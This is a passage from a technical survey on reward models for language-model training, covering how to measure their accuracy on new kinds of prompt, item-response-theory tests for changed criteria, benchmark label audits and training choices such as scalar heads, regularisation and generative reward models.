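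Overall accuracy can also hide the most important failure. Suppose one response in every comparison is a point more detailed than the other. In 80% of comparisons the two are equally cautious, and in the other 20% the more detailed response is a point less cautious. A reward model with weights of 0.8 for detail and 0.5 for caution always picks the more detailed response.

| Comparisons | Accuracy on how-to questions | Accuracy on dose questions |
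|---|---|---|
| Detail only | 69% | 69% |
| Detail against caution | 57% | 33% |
| All, in an 80:20 mixture | 67% | 62% |

The overall drop is only 5 points, and detecting it reliably would take well over a thousand labels. But with 60 labels on dose comparisons that trade detail against caution, an accuracy near 33% would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so it would clearly show that the model usually gets these comparisons wrong. The developer should therefore report accuracy separately for the kinds of pair where criteria might change.

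### Adding a language model's labels

A language model can judge thousands of comparisons cheaply, but its judgments may be biased. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels in their benchmark matched human choices 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) combines many such labels with a few human ones to correct the bias.

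Suppose people and a language model both judge $n$ comparisons, and the language model alone judges $N$ more. Let $\bar H_n$ be the reward model's accuracy according to people, and let $\bar J_n$ and $\bar J_N$ be its accuracy according to the language model on the two sets. The combined estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\lambda\bar J_N+\big(\bar H_n-\lambda\bar J_n\big).$$

If both sets are random samples from the same pool, $\bar J_N$ and $\bar J_n$ have the same expected value. The language model's bias then cancels for any fixed weight $\lambda$, and only the precision depends on how good its judgments are. The variance is roughly

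$$\frac{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(J)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(H-\lambda J)}{n},$$

where $H$ and $J$ are 1 if the reward model is right on a comparison, according to people and the language model respectively, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses $\lambda$ to minimize this.

Suppose people judge 100 dose comparisons and find the reward model right on 66. The language model judges the same 100 and marks the reward model right on 77, and its verdicts match people's on 75 of the 100. It also marks the reward model right on 80% of another 2,000 comparisons.

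| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 66% | 9.3 points |
| Language model's labels only | 80% | 1.8 points, ignoring bias |
| Combined, $\lambda=1$ | 69% | 9.7 points |
| Combined, $\lambda=0.44$ | 67% | 8.5 points |

Using only the language model's labels gives a precise but badly biased estimate. Combining them with the human labels at full weight removes the bias, but the result is slightly less precise than using the human labels alone. With the best weight, the 100 human labels give as much precision as about 119 would alone. Unlimited extra labels from this language model would raise that only to about 120, because its judgments don't match people's closely enough.

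Boyeau and colleagues found gains of a similar size on real data. They used 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes to estimate the strengths of 20 language models, with GPT-4o mini as the extra judge. The combined method was as precise as the ordinary one would be with 20% to 25% more human votes, and other judges gave gains of up to 35%.

The guarantee fails if the human-labeled comparisons are not a random sample of the target pool, although Boyeau and colleagues also derive versions that adjust for some differences between the two sets. The how-to developer therefore needs at least some human labels on dose questions. Using only the existing how-to labels to correct a language model's judgments about doses would assume that the language model's bias is the same on both subjects. If it also undervalues caution in medical answers, the correction would leave that error in place.

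## Finding which criteria change between kinds of prompt: tests from item response theory

A drop in accuracy on dose questions would show that the reward model has a problem there, but it wouldn't show which of people's criteria had changed. Exam designers face a similar problem when a question is unexpectedly hard for one group of students. They study it with item response theory, a family of statistical models of how people answer test questions.

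### The Rasch model and discrimination

In the simplest of these, the Rasch model, a person with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$\sigma(\theta-b).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to a person and a question, with a correct answer counting as a win for the person. Someone with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 1.

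Many tests need a second number for each question, its discrimination $a$, which changes the formula to $\sigma(a(\theta-b))$. When $a$ is large, slightly stronger students do much better. When it is near zero, strong and weak students do about equally well, so the question is a poor measure of ability. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) uses both numbers to decide which texts are worth paying people to evaluate.

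Difficulty has no counterpart in comparisons within one prompt, because it would act as a prompt offset and cancel. Discrimination does have one:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(a(x)\,[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\big).$$

Here $a(x)$ measures how sharply people separate responses to prompt $x$. The scores of the two sink responses differ by 1.2, so 65% of people choose the higher-scoring one if $a$ is 0.5, 77% if it is 1, and 92% if it is 2. A low value could mean people hardly care which response they get, or that labelers know too little about the subject to tell the two apart.

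A positive $a(x)$ doesn't affect which response ranks first, so it doesn't change which response best-of-N selects. It can affect reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward gap is balanced against the drift penalty. A change in criteria is more serious because it can change the rankings themselves. Halving the weights on both detail and caution, from 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.25, keeps every ranking the same, but changing only the weight on caution reverses some of them. A useful test has to distinguish a change in scale from a change in criteria.

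### Predicting the difficulty of questions nobody has answered

In 1973, the year Springall added features to paired comparisons, Gerhard Fischer did much the same for exam questions. Baghaei and Kubinger, in *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R*, introduce Fischer's linear logistic test model as a Rasch model with linear constraints. It gives question $i$ the difficulty

$$b_i=\sum_k q_{ik}\,\eta_k+c,$$

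where $q_{ik}$ records how much of feature $k$ the question has, $\eta_k$ is what that feature adds to the difficulty, and $c$ is a constant. Once a test designer has estimated the $\eta_k$, a new question with known features has a predicted difficulty before anyone answers it.

Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, tried this on puzzles such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, where the solver supplies the next number. Their features, five mental operations such as noticing that two series alternate, explained 69% of the variance in difficulty across 49 puzzles. Elsewhere the figure ranges from about 65% for a teachers' reading exam, cited in *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013), to 88% for the spatial puzzles in *Exploring the Influence of Item Characteristics in a Spatial Reasoning Task*.

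These figures overstate how well the method works, because they describe the same questions used to make the estimates. To measure the overstatement, Baghaei and Hohensinn (2017), in *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model*, replaced the real features of two language tests with random ones. The random features still produced difficulties that correlated with the true ones at 0.50 to 0.55 on average. This is about what one would expect, since six meaningless features can explain roughly 6/22 of the variance among 23 questions, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.52. The real features reached 0.85 on the listening test, higher than at least 95% of the random sets, and 0.72 on the reading test, just short of that threshold. A developer who uses six features to explain preferences on 20 kinds of prompt should run the same check.

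### Why the exact model fails, and the error term that repairs it

The usual test of Fischer's model compares it with a Rasch model in which every question has its own difficulty. Fischer's model nearly always fits significantly worse. For the spatial puzzles, the features explained 88% of the variance, but the fit statistic still worsened by 54.2, where anything above 11.1 is significant. *Mental Rotation Performance* also reports a clear rejection of Fischer's model, even though the features explained 81% of the variance.

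The reason is that the formula for $b_i$ has no room for error. It requires two questions with the same features to be exactly equally hard, and with enough answers a test will detect any departure from that. De Boeck (2008), in *Random Item IRT Models*, calls the exact model unrealistic and uses a version with an added term,

$$b_i=\sum_k q_{ik}\,\eta_k+c+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is normally distributed. It does the same job as the prompt-specific residual in a reward model.

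De Boeck applied both versions to a questionnaire in which 316 students said whether they would curse, scold or shout in frustrating situations, such as a bus failing to stop. "Difficulty" here means reluctance to say yes. The features explained 87.5% of the variance in difficulty, reducing it from 1.28 to 0.16, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.4. If the features predict that a person has a 50% chance of saying yes to a new item, the true chance could easily be 40% or 60%.

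The error term also raised the standard errors of the estimated effects from about 0.06 to between 0.12 and 0.15. The smaller figures were wrong because they reflected only the noise in people's answers, not the uncertainty from estimating the features' effects with 24 items. In Loe and colleagues' data, one of the five operations was a significant predictor only without the error term.

### Difficulty and discrimination predicted from text

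Listing features by hand is slow, and recent work instead predicts difficulty from the question's text. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) collected the answers of 172 language models to 217,268 benchmark questions and trained a linear model to predict each question's difficulty from its embedding. On held-out data, the predicted difficulties anticipated right and wrong answers about as well as difficulties estimated from the answers themselves.

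Difficulty for people seems harder to predict. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes a 2024 attempt to use a varied group of language models as stand-ins for students in a database course. The difficulties estimated from the models correlated at only 0.35 with those from the real students.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to compute a reward. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for judging responses to one prompt. The method treats each criterion as an exam question and each response as a student, and the reward is the response's estimated ability. A network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and criterion, so the method works on rubrics it has never seen. Predicted and actual difficulty had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.48,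 which was accurate enough to be useful. A language model trained on this reward satisfied 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on the usual weighted sum. But each reward was tested in only one training run, and the network kept learning from new verdicts during training, which a developer with no labels on the new prompts couldn't do.

Discrimination is much harder to predict. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, asked 42 language models to estimate it for 793 reading questions that students had answered. Within a level of English, the median correlation with the true values was 0.012, and the best of 168 set-ups reached 0.172. Having the models answer the questions and calculating discrimination from their answers raised the correlation to 0.231, which is still too weak to replace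 student data.

Discrimination also carries over poorly between translations of the same question. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted item response models to the answers of 102 language models on the same mathematics questions in 11 languages, in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* Between pairs of languages, the average rank correlation was 0.47 for difficulty and 0.10 for discrimination. Within a language, estimates from two halves of the models agreed well, so noise isn't the main explanation for the low correlations.

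This evidence comes from exam questions, so it applies to preference prompts only by analogy. It suggests that a developer shouldn't expect to infer from the text of a dose question how sharply people will distinguish between the answers, and will probably need labels to find out.

### When a question works differently for two groups

A long story in a mathematics question may make it harder for students who read the language poorly, even if they are as good at mathematics as their classmates. This is an example of differential item functioning (DIF), in which people of equal ability have different chances of answering correctly depending on their group. In the Rasch model, question $i$ then has difficulty $b_i$ in one group and $b_i+\delta_i$ in the other.

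DIF is a sign that the test lacks measurement invariance, the property of measuring the same thing in every group. *Position* (2025), a paper about giving human personality tests to language models, distinguishes a strong form of invariance from weaker ones. One weaker form requires each answer to depend on the trait equally strongly in both groups but allows the groups' baselines to differ. A reward model needs this form to rank responses to a single prompt. Its feature weights must match between kinds of prompt, but its baselines, the prompt offsets, can differ freely.

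A criterion's weight may change between kinds of prompt for good reason. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) warns that a flagged exam question may reflect a real difference in a subtopic the test is meant to cover, and that the cause is often hard to identify. Similarly, people reasonably want more caution in answers about medicine than in answers about squeaky doors. Their labels are correct, and the error comes from applying the weights learned from one kind of prompt to the other.

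### Anchors

To find out which questions changed, a test designer first has to put both groups on the same scale. De Boeck gives an example with five questions and two equally able groups. The difficulties are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in the first group and −1, 0, 0, 1 and 2 in the second, so only the first two questions have changed. If the designer does this by setting the average difficulty to zero in each group, the second group's values all fall by 0.4. The first two questions then seem harder for the second group by 0.6 instead of 1, and the other three seem easier by 0.4.

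The usual remedy is to choose anchor items, questions assumed to work the same way in both groups, and align the scales using only those. Another is a robust regression that treats changed questions as outliers. De Boeck simulated 20-question tests in which four questions had changed. When some of the four had become harder and others easier, and the groups were equally able, three standard methods misclassified 3% to 5% of questions. When all four had become harder, the standard methods misclassified 12% to 16%, while the robust methods misclassified at most 5%. The robust methods work only if a minority of the questions have changed.

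Reward models need anchors because discrimination can vary between kinds of prompt. Suppose the weights for how-to questions are 1.0 for accuracy, 0.8 for detail and 0.5 for caution. On dose questions, people care three times as much about caution, but labelers find these questions hard to judge, which halves every weight. The resulting weights are 0.5 for accuracy, 0.4 for detail and 0.75 for caution.

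| Criterion | How-to weight | Fitted dose weight | Dose weight, accuracy as anchor | Dose weight, caution as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Detail | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| Caution | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If the developer assumes that accuracy matters equally everywhere, only the weight on caution has changed. If the developer instead assumes that caution matters equally everywhere, accuracy and detail have both lost two thirds of their weight. Both accounts fit the labels equally well and rank the responses to a dose question the same way. The choice of anchor therefore doesn't affect best-of-N on dose questions, but it does affect what the developer concludes about the next medical topic.

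Dhar and colleagues used as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. They then tested each remaining question for a shift relative to English and traced the instability to particular questions rather than to whole languages. Choosing anchors from the data is practical but somewhat circular, because if most questions had shifted together, they would have looked stable.

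### The changed-weight test

For a reward model, the two groups are two kinds of prompt, and the weights on features take the place of difficulties. The developer fits the weights separately on each kind and divides the change in each weight by its standard error,

$$z=\frac{\hat w_{\text{new}}-\hat w_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{new}}^2+\text{SE}_{\text{old}}^2}}.$$

A value above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to arise by chance, but a developer who tests many features should correct for the number of tests, as Dhar and colleagues did.

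Suppose the weight on detail is 0.8 in training, and the new prompts, such as "In one line, what size washer fits a kitchen tap?", call for a short answer. The developer collects 200 comparisons in which one response has one more point of detail and the two are otherwise alike. The old model predicts that labelers will choose the more detailed response 138 times, but they choose it 80 times. The new weight is therefore $\log(80/120)$, or about −0.4.

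Each comparison provides about 0.24 units of information, so the standard error is $1/\sqrt{48}$, or 0.14. The weight has changed by −1.2, which is more than eight standard errors, or about 7.5 after allowing for an error of 0.07 in the old weight. The old model always prefers the more detailed response, so it is right on only 40% of these pairs. No anchor is necessary here, because a change in discrimination can shrink a weight but can't reverse its sign.

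The developer could detect a change this large with far fewer labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 22 comparisons if the weight moves by 1.2, 87 if it moves by 0.6, and 350 if it moves by 0.3. These figures assume that choices are nearly even and that the old weight is well measured.

The second assumption fails for caution. When only 10 of the 1,000 how-to comparisons are about caution, the old weight has a standard error of 0.63. The true change on dose questions, from 0.5 to 1.5, is then at most about 1.6 standard errors, however many dose labels the developer buys. Detecting the change reliably would require more how-to comparisons about caution. A result of "no significant change" would not show that the weight stayed the same, so the developer should look at the interval for the change instead.

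The standard error depends on the number of prompts as well as the number of labels. If the weight on detail varies across short-answer prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.15 when the 200 comparisons come from 200 prompts and 0.27 when they come from five. Leaving out this variation would repeat the mistake of using Fischer's model without an error term.

With a neural network, nobody can refit thousands of weights from 200 labels. The developer can instead use the network's own reward gap $G$ as one input to a small regression and add a few named features:

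$$P=\sigma\Big(a\,G+\sum_k\delta_k\,\Delta_k\Big).$$

$\Delta_k$ is the difference between the two responses on feature $k$. If nothing has changed, $a$ is 1 and every $\delta_k$ is 0. If only $a$ has fallen, people are less decisive. In the short-answer example, $\delta$ for detail is −1.2. The pairs have to differ in more than one way, or $a$ and $\delta$ can't be told apart. The regression can also detect changes only in features that someone has named.

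### Auditing benchmark labels

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the theory to look for wrong labels. They gathered the answers of 114 models, including six reward models, to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, among them RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Normally, stronger models are more likely to pick the answer the benchmark counts as correct. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once assuming a very strong model would always pick that answer and once assuming it never would. If the second version fits better, the label is suspect. In one such item, the response labeled as better says that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

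The method flagged 874 items. A strong language model, weighing several other models' opinions, judged 81% of them mislabeled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the items that weren't flagged. Leaving out matters of taste, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabeled. The flagged items were concentrated in certain parts of the data, such as the hardest chat comparisons in RM-Bench, where a terse correct response is paired with a detailed flawed one and the method flagged 32%.

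In the audit, the eight-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 agreed with the suspect label on 78% of flagged preference items, while the other reward models averaged 38%. This model leads RewardBench 2 among ordinary reward models but did worst in the test of large disagreements. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers tuned it too closely to them. They can't tell which because the training data aren't public. Either way, its benchmark scores are a poor guide to how it would do on dose questions.

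A developer can run the same audit on a private test set without buying more human labels, but it needs many models. The share of true mislabels among the top 100 flagged labels fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. If most strong models undervalue caution about medicines on a new kind of prompt, the labels of careful parents will look like errors, and deleting them will remove the evidence that the criterion changed. People should therefore review flagged labels before anyone discards them.

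### When one scale is not enough

The Rasch model gives each person a single ability, which is often a simplification. Truong and colleagues measured how well their model separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their model scored 0.83 when it gave each language model one ability, and 0.87 when it gave each a separate ability for each dataset. Land and Bikel found that reward models did better on preference benchmarks, and worse on factual multiple-choice questions, than their overall ability would suggest.

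*Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) attributes DIF to a second trait that the test wasn't meant to measure, like reading skill in a mathematics exam. The changed-weight test can mislead for the same reason. Suppose that each extra point of detail makes a response one unit longer. On prompts that call for a short answer, people may give detail the same weight as before, 0.8, but give length a weight of −1.2. A regression that includes only detail will then give it a weight of −0.4, as if people had come to dislike detail. A response that had more detail in the same number of words would get a lower score when it should get a higher one. To separate the two criteria, the developer needs pairs of responses that are equally long but differ in detail.

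Reward models may not encode all the criteria either. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, trained simple classifiers on reward models' last hidden states to see whether these encoded six qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and harmlessness. For UltraRM-13B, the classifier recognised helpful responses 74.5% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a similar Llama 2 chat model without reward training. On harmlessness, UltraRM scored 54.5% and the chat model 78.1%. Another reward model also scored 54.5%, which suggests that both classifiers had learned only to give the more common answer. Even if a hidden state no longer encodes caution, the changed-weight test can still show that people want more caution on dose questions.

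## Training choices that affect accuracy on new prompts

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can differ quite a bit in accuracy on new prompts. The developer's choices of model form, training objective and data all affect this accuracy, but few of them help when people's criteria change.

### A scalar head or the policy's own probabilities

A language model trained with DPO can be used to score responses with an implicit reward, $\beta\log\rho(x,y)$, which is higher for responses that training has made more likely. Lin and colleagues, among others, found that this score generalises worse than a reward model with a scalar head. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates why, given that both kinds of model can share the same data, loss and starting network.

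Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, which is harder. One popular explanation had assumed otherwise. To score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, the model never needs to make correct responses more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as before. They also trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit each point once. The scalar head was right on 98.0% of test comparisons. The implicit model was right on 99.3%, but it could not produce any correct cycles.

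Their own explanation comes from following one training step. Suppose the layers beneath the scalar head stay fixed, and the preferred and rejected responses have hidden states $h^+$ and $h^-$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the score of any other response, with hidden state $\bar h$, by

$$\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(\text{gap})\big)\;\bar h^\top(h^+-h^-).$$

If the hidden state has only two features, detail and caution, and the labeler picks the seven-step sink response, then $h^+-h^-$ is (2, −2). With $\eta=0.1$, the gradient step raises the reward gap between the sink responses by about 0.18. It raises the gap between the two ibuprofen responses by the same amount, because they have the same features as the sink responses.

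In an implicit model, the change in score also depends on the exact words. Training makes the words of the preferred response more likely, and because the probabilities of the next word add up to one, other words that would fit in the same place become less likely. A paraphrase of a good response can therefore lose score. Razin and colleagues trained an implicit model and a model with a scalar head to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both were perfect on new prompts when the responses kept their original wording. When the responses were paraphrased, the model with the scalar head was still perfect, but the implicit model was right only about 2% of the time.

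They then trained six language models of one to eight billion parameters on UltraFeedback, once in each form.

| Test | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same comparisons with responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row is a clear exception to the claim that implicit rewards generalise worse, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. When they trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code, both forms of reward model scored close to chance. A scalar head is the better default when the answers are of a familiar kind but worded differently. For a new subject, the evidence doesn't favour either form. The mathematics and code tests also have objectively correct answers, so they don't show what happens when people's preferences change.

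### Protecting the hidden states

A new scalar head starts with random weights, and fitting it can distort the useful features that the network learned in pretraining. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the network's original text-generating layer next to the scalar head and trained both:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{comparisons}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{text}}.$$

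In the simplest version, the second loss trains the model to make the preferred responses more likely as text, so its hidden states must stay good enough for generating text. Adding this loss to a two-billion-parameter model trained on 400,000 comparisons raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.2% on familiar data, and from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With 40,000 comparisons, the gain on HHH-Alignment was larger, from 70.3% to 78.7%. Freezing the network entirely was worse than ordinary training, so the pretrained features need some adjustment.

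Later results are mixed. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of penalty raised an eight-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy from 74.1% to 77.4% but lowered a three-billion-parameter model's from 72.8% to 71.2%. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models trained this way, using best-of-N on prompts from a different source than the training data. As N grew, the true quality of the chosen responses fell with a two-billion-parameter reward model but showed no clear decline with a seven-billion-parameter one. The paper also reports that the two losses conflict, which makes training sensitive to $\alpha$. Anchoring the hidden states to a frozen copy, as Le and colleagues did, has also had mixed results.

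### Limiting the spread of scores

A score is the length of the head's weight vector, times the length of the hidden state, times the cosine of the angle between them. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, observed that the head's length stays near 1 throughout training. The loss keeps falling as gaps widen, even on pairs the model already ranks correctly, so training pushes the hidden states further apart, and their lengths become very uneven. Hong and colleagues blame this spread for poor results on unfamiliar text. Their remedy is to penalise the average score in each training batch of $B$ comparisons:

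$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(r_i^+ + r_i^-\big)\right)^2.$$

The gradient of this penalty is the same for every score in the batch, and a pair scored 10 and −10 incurs no penalty, so it doesn't push hardest against extreme scores, contrary to what they say. Averaged over random batches, the penalty in brackets equals $\mu^2+s^2/B$, where $\mu$ is the overall mean score and $s^2$ is the variance, across prompts, of the average score of a prompt's two responses. It therefore mainly shrinks differences in average score between prompts. These include the prompt offsets that comparisons leave free, but also real differences in how good the responses are.

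The experiments trained on UltraFeedback prompts, used the existing reward model ArmoRM as the true preference, and tested new prompts and new response writers separately. Whatever the mechanism, the penalty gave the best agreement with ArmoRM in every test. A loss designed to widen the gaps further did worse than ordinary training, which fits the proposed explanation.

In the same experiment, the ordinary reward model's rankings on new prompts had a correlation of 0.705 with ArmoRM's (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings). The correlation fell to 0.587 when the language models that wrote the responses were unfamiliar too. Developers should therefore collect responses from several language models.

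Results on RM-Bench are less encouraging. The worse response has the more elaborate style in the benchmark's hard pairs, and the better response has it in the easy pairs.

| RM-Bench pairs | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 47.8% | 55.7% |
| Normal | 74.0% | 72.5% |
| Easy | 88.4% | 81.9% |
| Overall | 70.1% | 70.0% |

The penalty seems to have weakened the model's preference for elaborate style without improving its overall accuracy. That can still help in reinforcement learning, which tends to exploit such a preference. A language model trained with the penalised reward model wrote 40% shorter responses, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, rose by 7%.

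### Joint training on attribute ratings

Some datasets rate each response on separate attributes, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. Zhang and colleagues add a second head that predicts these ratings from the same hidden state as the scalar head. If $W$ holds the second head's weights and $a$ is the list of ratings, the combined loss is

$$-\log\sigma(r^+-r^-)+\lVert W^\top h-a\rVert^2,$$

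averaged over the comparisons and the rated responses, which can come from different prompts.

The developer training on how-to prompts could also train the model on ratings of caution, so that the hidden state keeps representing caution even if it hardly affected the how-to labels. The scalar head would still give caution the weight it learned from how-to comparisons, but a few dozen comparisons on dose questions could then correct that weight. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this use of ratings.

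Joint training raised a two-billion-parameter model's general accuracy on RewardBench from 68.2% to 72.8% with 400,000 comparisons, and from 64.2% to 71.0% with 40,000. Part of the gain may come from the extra data that the ratings provide. The best version of the text-generation penalty, which needs no ratings, reached 71.5% and 69.5%, respectively.

Attribute ratings are expensive, and adding a model trained on too few of them can make a reward model's scores less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of a separate attribute model with those of an ordinary reward model, best-of-N on unfamiliar prompts gave worse results than with the ordinary reward model alone. Training both heads on a shared hidden state avoided this and also made the attribute head more accurate. With 20,000 rated examples, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 66.0% on RewardBench when trained on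 ratings alone and 79.9% when trained jointly. The jointly trained scalar head worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute head, so a developer with weak ratings can use them in training and then score responses with the scalar head alone.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a high score from the scalar head guarantees a minimum average attribute score, if ratings and preferences are positively related in the training data. But an average can hide a low score on the attribute that matters. A response about dosage that scores 4 for detail and 0 for caution has the same average as one that scores 2 for both.

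### Generative reward models

A generative reward model is a language model that reads the prompt and both responses and outputs "A" or "B". It keeps its original output layer, so training doesn't have to fit a randomly initialized head. Wang and colleagues compared this kind of model with one that has a scalar head, training both on the same 400,000 comparisons from the same eight-billion-parameter starting model.

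| Model | Familiar data | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Generative | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| GRAM, generative with an extra training stage | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

With three billion parameters, the plain generative model again beat the scalar head by 6 points on RewardBench, but by only 1.1 points on HHH-Alignment. At both sizes, a developer who chose between them by accuracy on familiar data would have picked the scalar head, which did worse on other data.

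Wang and colleagues suggest that judging two responses in one text discourages overfitting because the task is harder and more varied. Seeing both responses together may also help directly. Razin and colleagues tested a generative model that judges one response at a time and found that their main conclusions about scalar heads also applied to it.

GRAM's extra stage needs no preference labels. The model first learns to write two different responses to each prompt, and only then learns from comparisons. That second stage uses label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. For a gap $g$ in favour of the preferred response, the loss is

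$$-\log\sigma(g)+\epsilon g.$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$ the loss is smallest at $g=\log 9$, or about 2.2, so training has no reason to widen gaps beyond that.

The unlabeled stage works best with text from the target subject. Wang and colleagues trained models on 5,000 labeled comparisons of summaries. An ordinary reward model reached 56.5% accuracy. GRAM reached 67.4% when its unlabeled stage contained no summaries, 71.6% with general data that included some, and 74.7% with summaries only. The how-to developer could generate thousands of pairs of dose answers for this stage without paying labelers. This would make dose answers more familiar to the model, but it couldn't show the model how people weigh caution against detail.

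A model that compares two responses at a time is also slower to use. Finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, or 30 model calls if each pair appears in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first response.

### Criteria written in words

A scalar head applies old preferences to a new prompt through shared features. With a generative model, the developer can also write the criterion down: "For questions about medicine, prefer the answer that asks about body weight and other medicines, even if it gives less detail." In the regression, this amounts to setting $v$, the extra weight on caution for dose questions, by hand instead of estimating it. Applying the criterion requires interpreting the sentence and recognising medical questions, both of which the model learned to do from other text. The criterion can therefore apply even if no comparison involved medicine or anything like it.

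The information then comes from the developer instead of the labelers, so it can be wrong in new ways. A sentence that favours caution doesn't specify whether the weight should be 0.8 or 1.5. The sentence may also have no effect on the model's scores, or change them in cases where it shouldn't apply. Zhou and Li found that judges that rank several responses at once often changed their rankings when the prompt was reworded, so the wording of a criterion may matter as well. A simple test is to score the same dose pairs with the criterion, without it, and with its meaning reversed.

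Yazdani and colleagues' rubrics are one version of this approach, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also sets the reward separately for each prompt. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) compares generative models that reason in breadth before judging, by covering many criteria, with models that reason in depth, by examining the substance closely. After supervised training, breadth averaged 66.4% on tests of subjective preference and depth 62.6%, but another pair of models in the same comparison tied at 67.8%. A developer can also supply the reward model with facts. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a generative reward model that checks responses against known solutions, and a dosing table from the medicine's leaflet could be used the same way.

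There is little evidence from matched comparisons that specific written criteria carry over to new prompts. In Wang and colleagues' matched comparison, the example instruction covers only quality, relevance and clarity, so the generative model's advantage there isn't evidence that a rule for medicine would carry over. They also report that GPT-4o, which judged from instructions without training on their comparisons, scored 84.6% on RewardBench. That is well above their scalar head, but GPT-4o is a different and more capable model. Of the training choices in this section, only written criteria could handle a change of criterion without new labels, but the evidence for them is probably the weakest.

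### More prompts or more comparisons per prompt

With a fixed budget, the developer can label many prompts once or fewer prompts several times. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) tested this choice most directly, using 11,000 mathematics questions. Five solutions to every question make about 55,000 training examples, as do 40 solutions to each of an eighth of the questions. With the same number of examples, reward models trained on more questions consistently did better in best-of-N, and the advantage grew with N. Accuracy also rose almost linearly with the number of questions. But the experiment didn't test prompts with different criteria, since what makes a solution correct is the same for every question.

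*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) reports that adding responses helps more than adding prompts, the opposite of the mathematics result. But it tested language models trained to write responses, not reward models trained to score them, so the two results don't directly conflict.

Spreading the labels is the right choice if every comparison costs the same, as the earlier example with 40 comparisons on dose questions showed. In practice, a new prompt has its own cost, because someone has to find it and the labeler has to read and understand it. Suppose this costs as much as $c$ comparisons. If one comparison measures a weight with variance $s^2$, and the weight varies between prompts with variance $\tau^2$, the best number of comparisons per prompt is about

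$$k=\sqrt{c\,s^2/\tau^2}.$$

In the dose example, $s^2$ is 4 and $\tau^2$ is 0.4, so $k$ is about 4.5 if $c$ is 2. A budget of 120 units covers either one comparison on each of 40 prompts or four on each of 20. The variance left on another dose question is 0.49 with one comparison per prompt and 0.46 with four.

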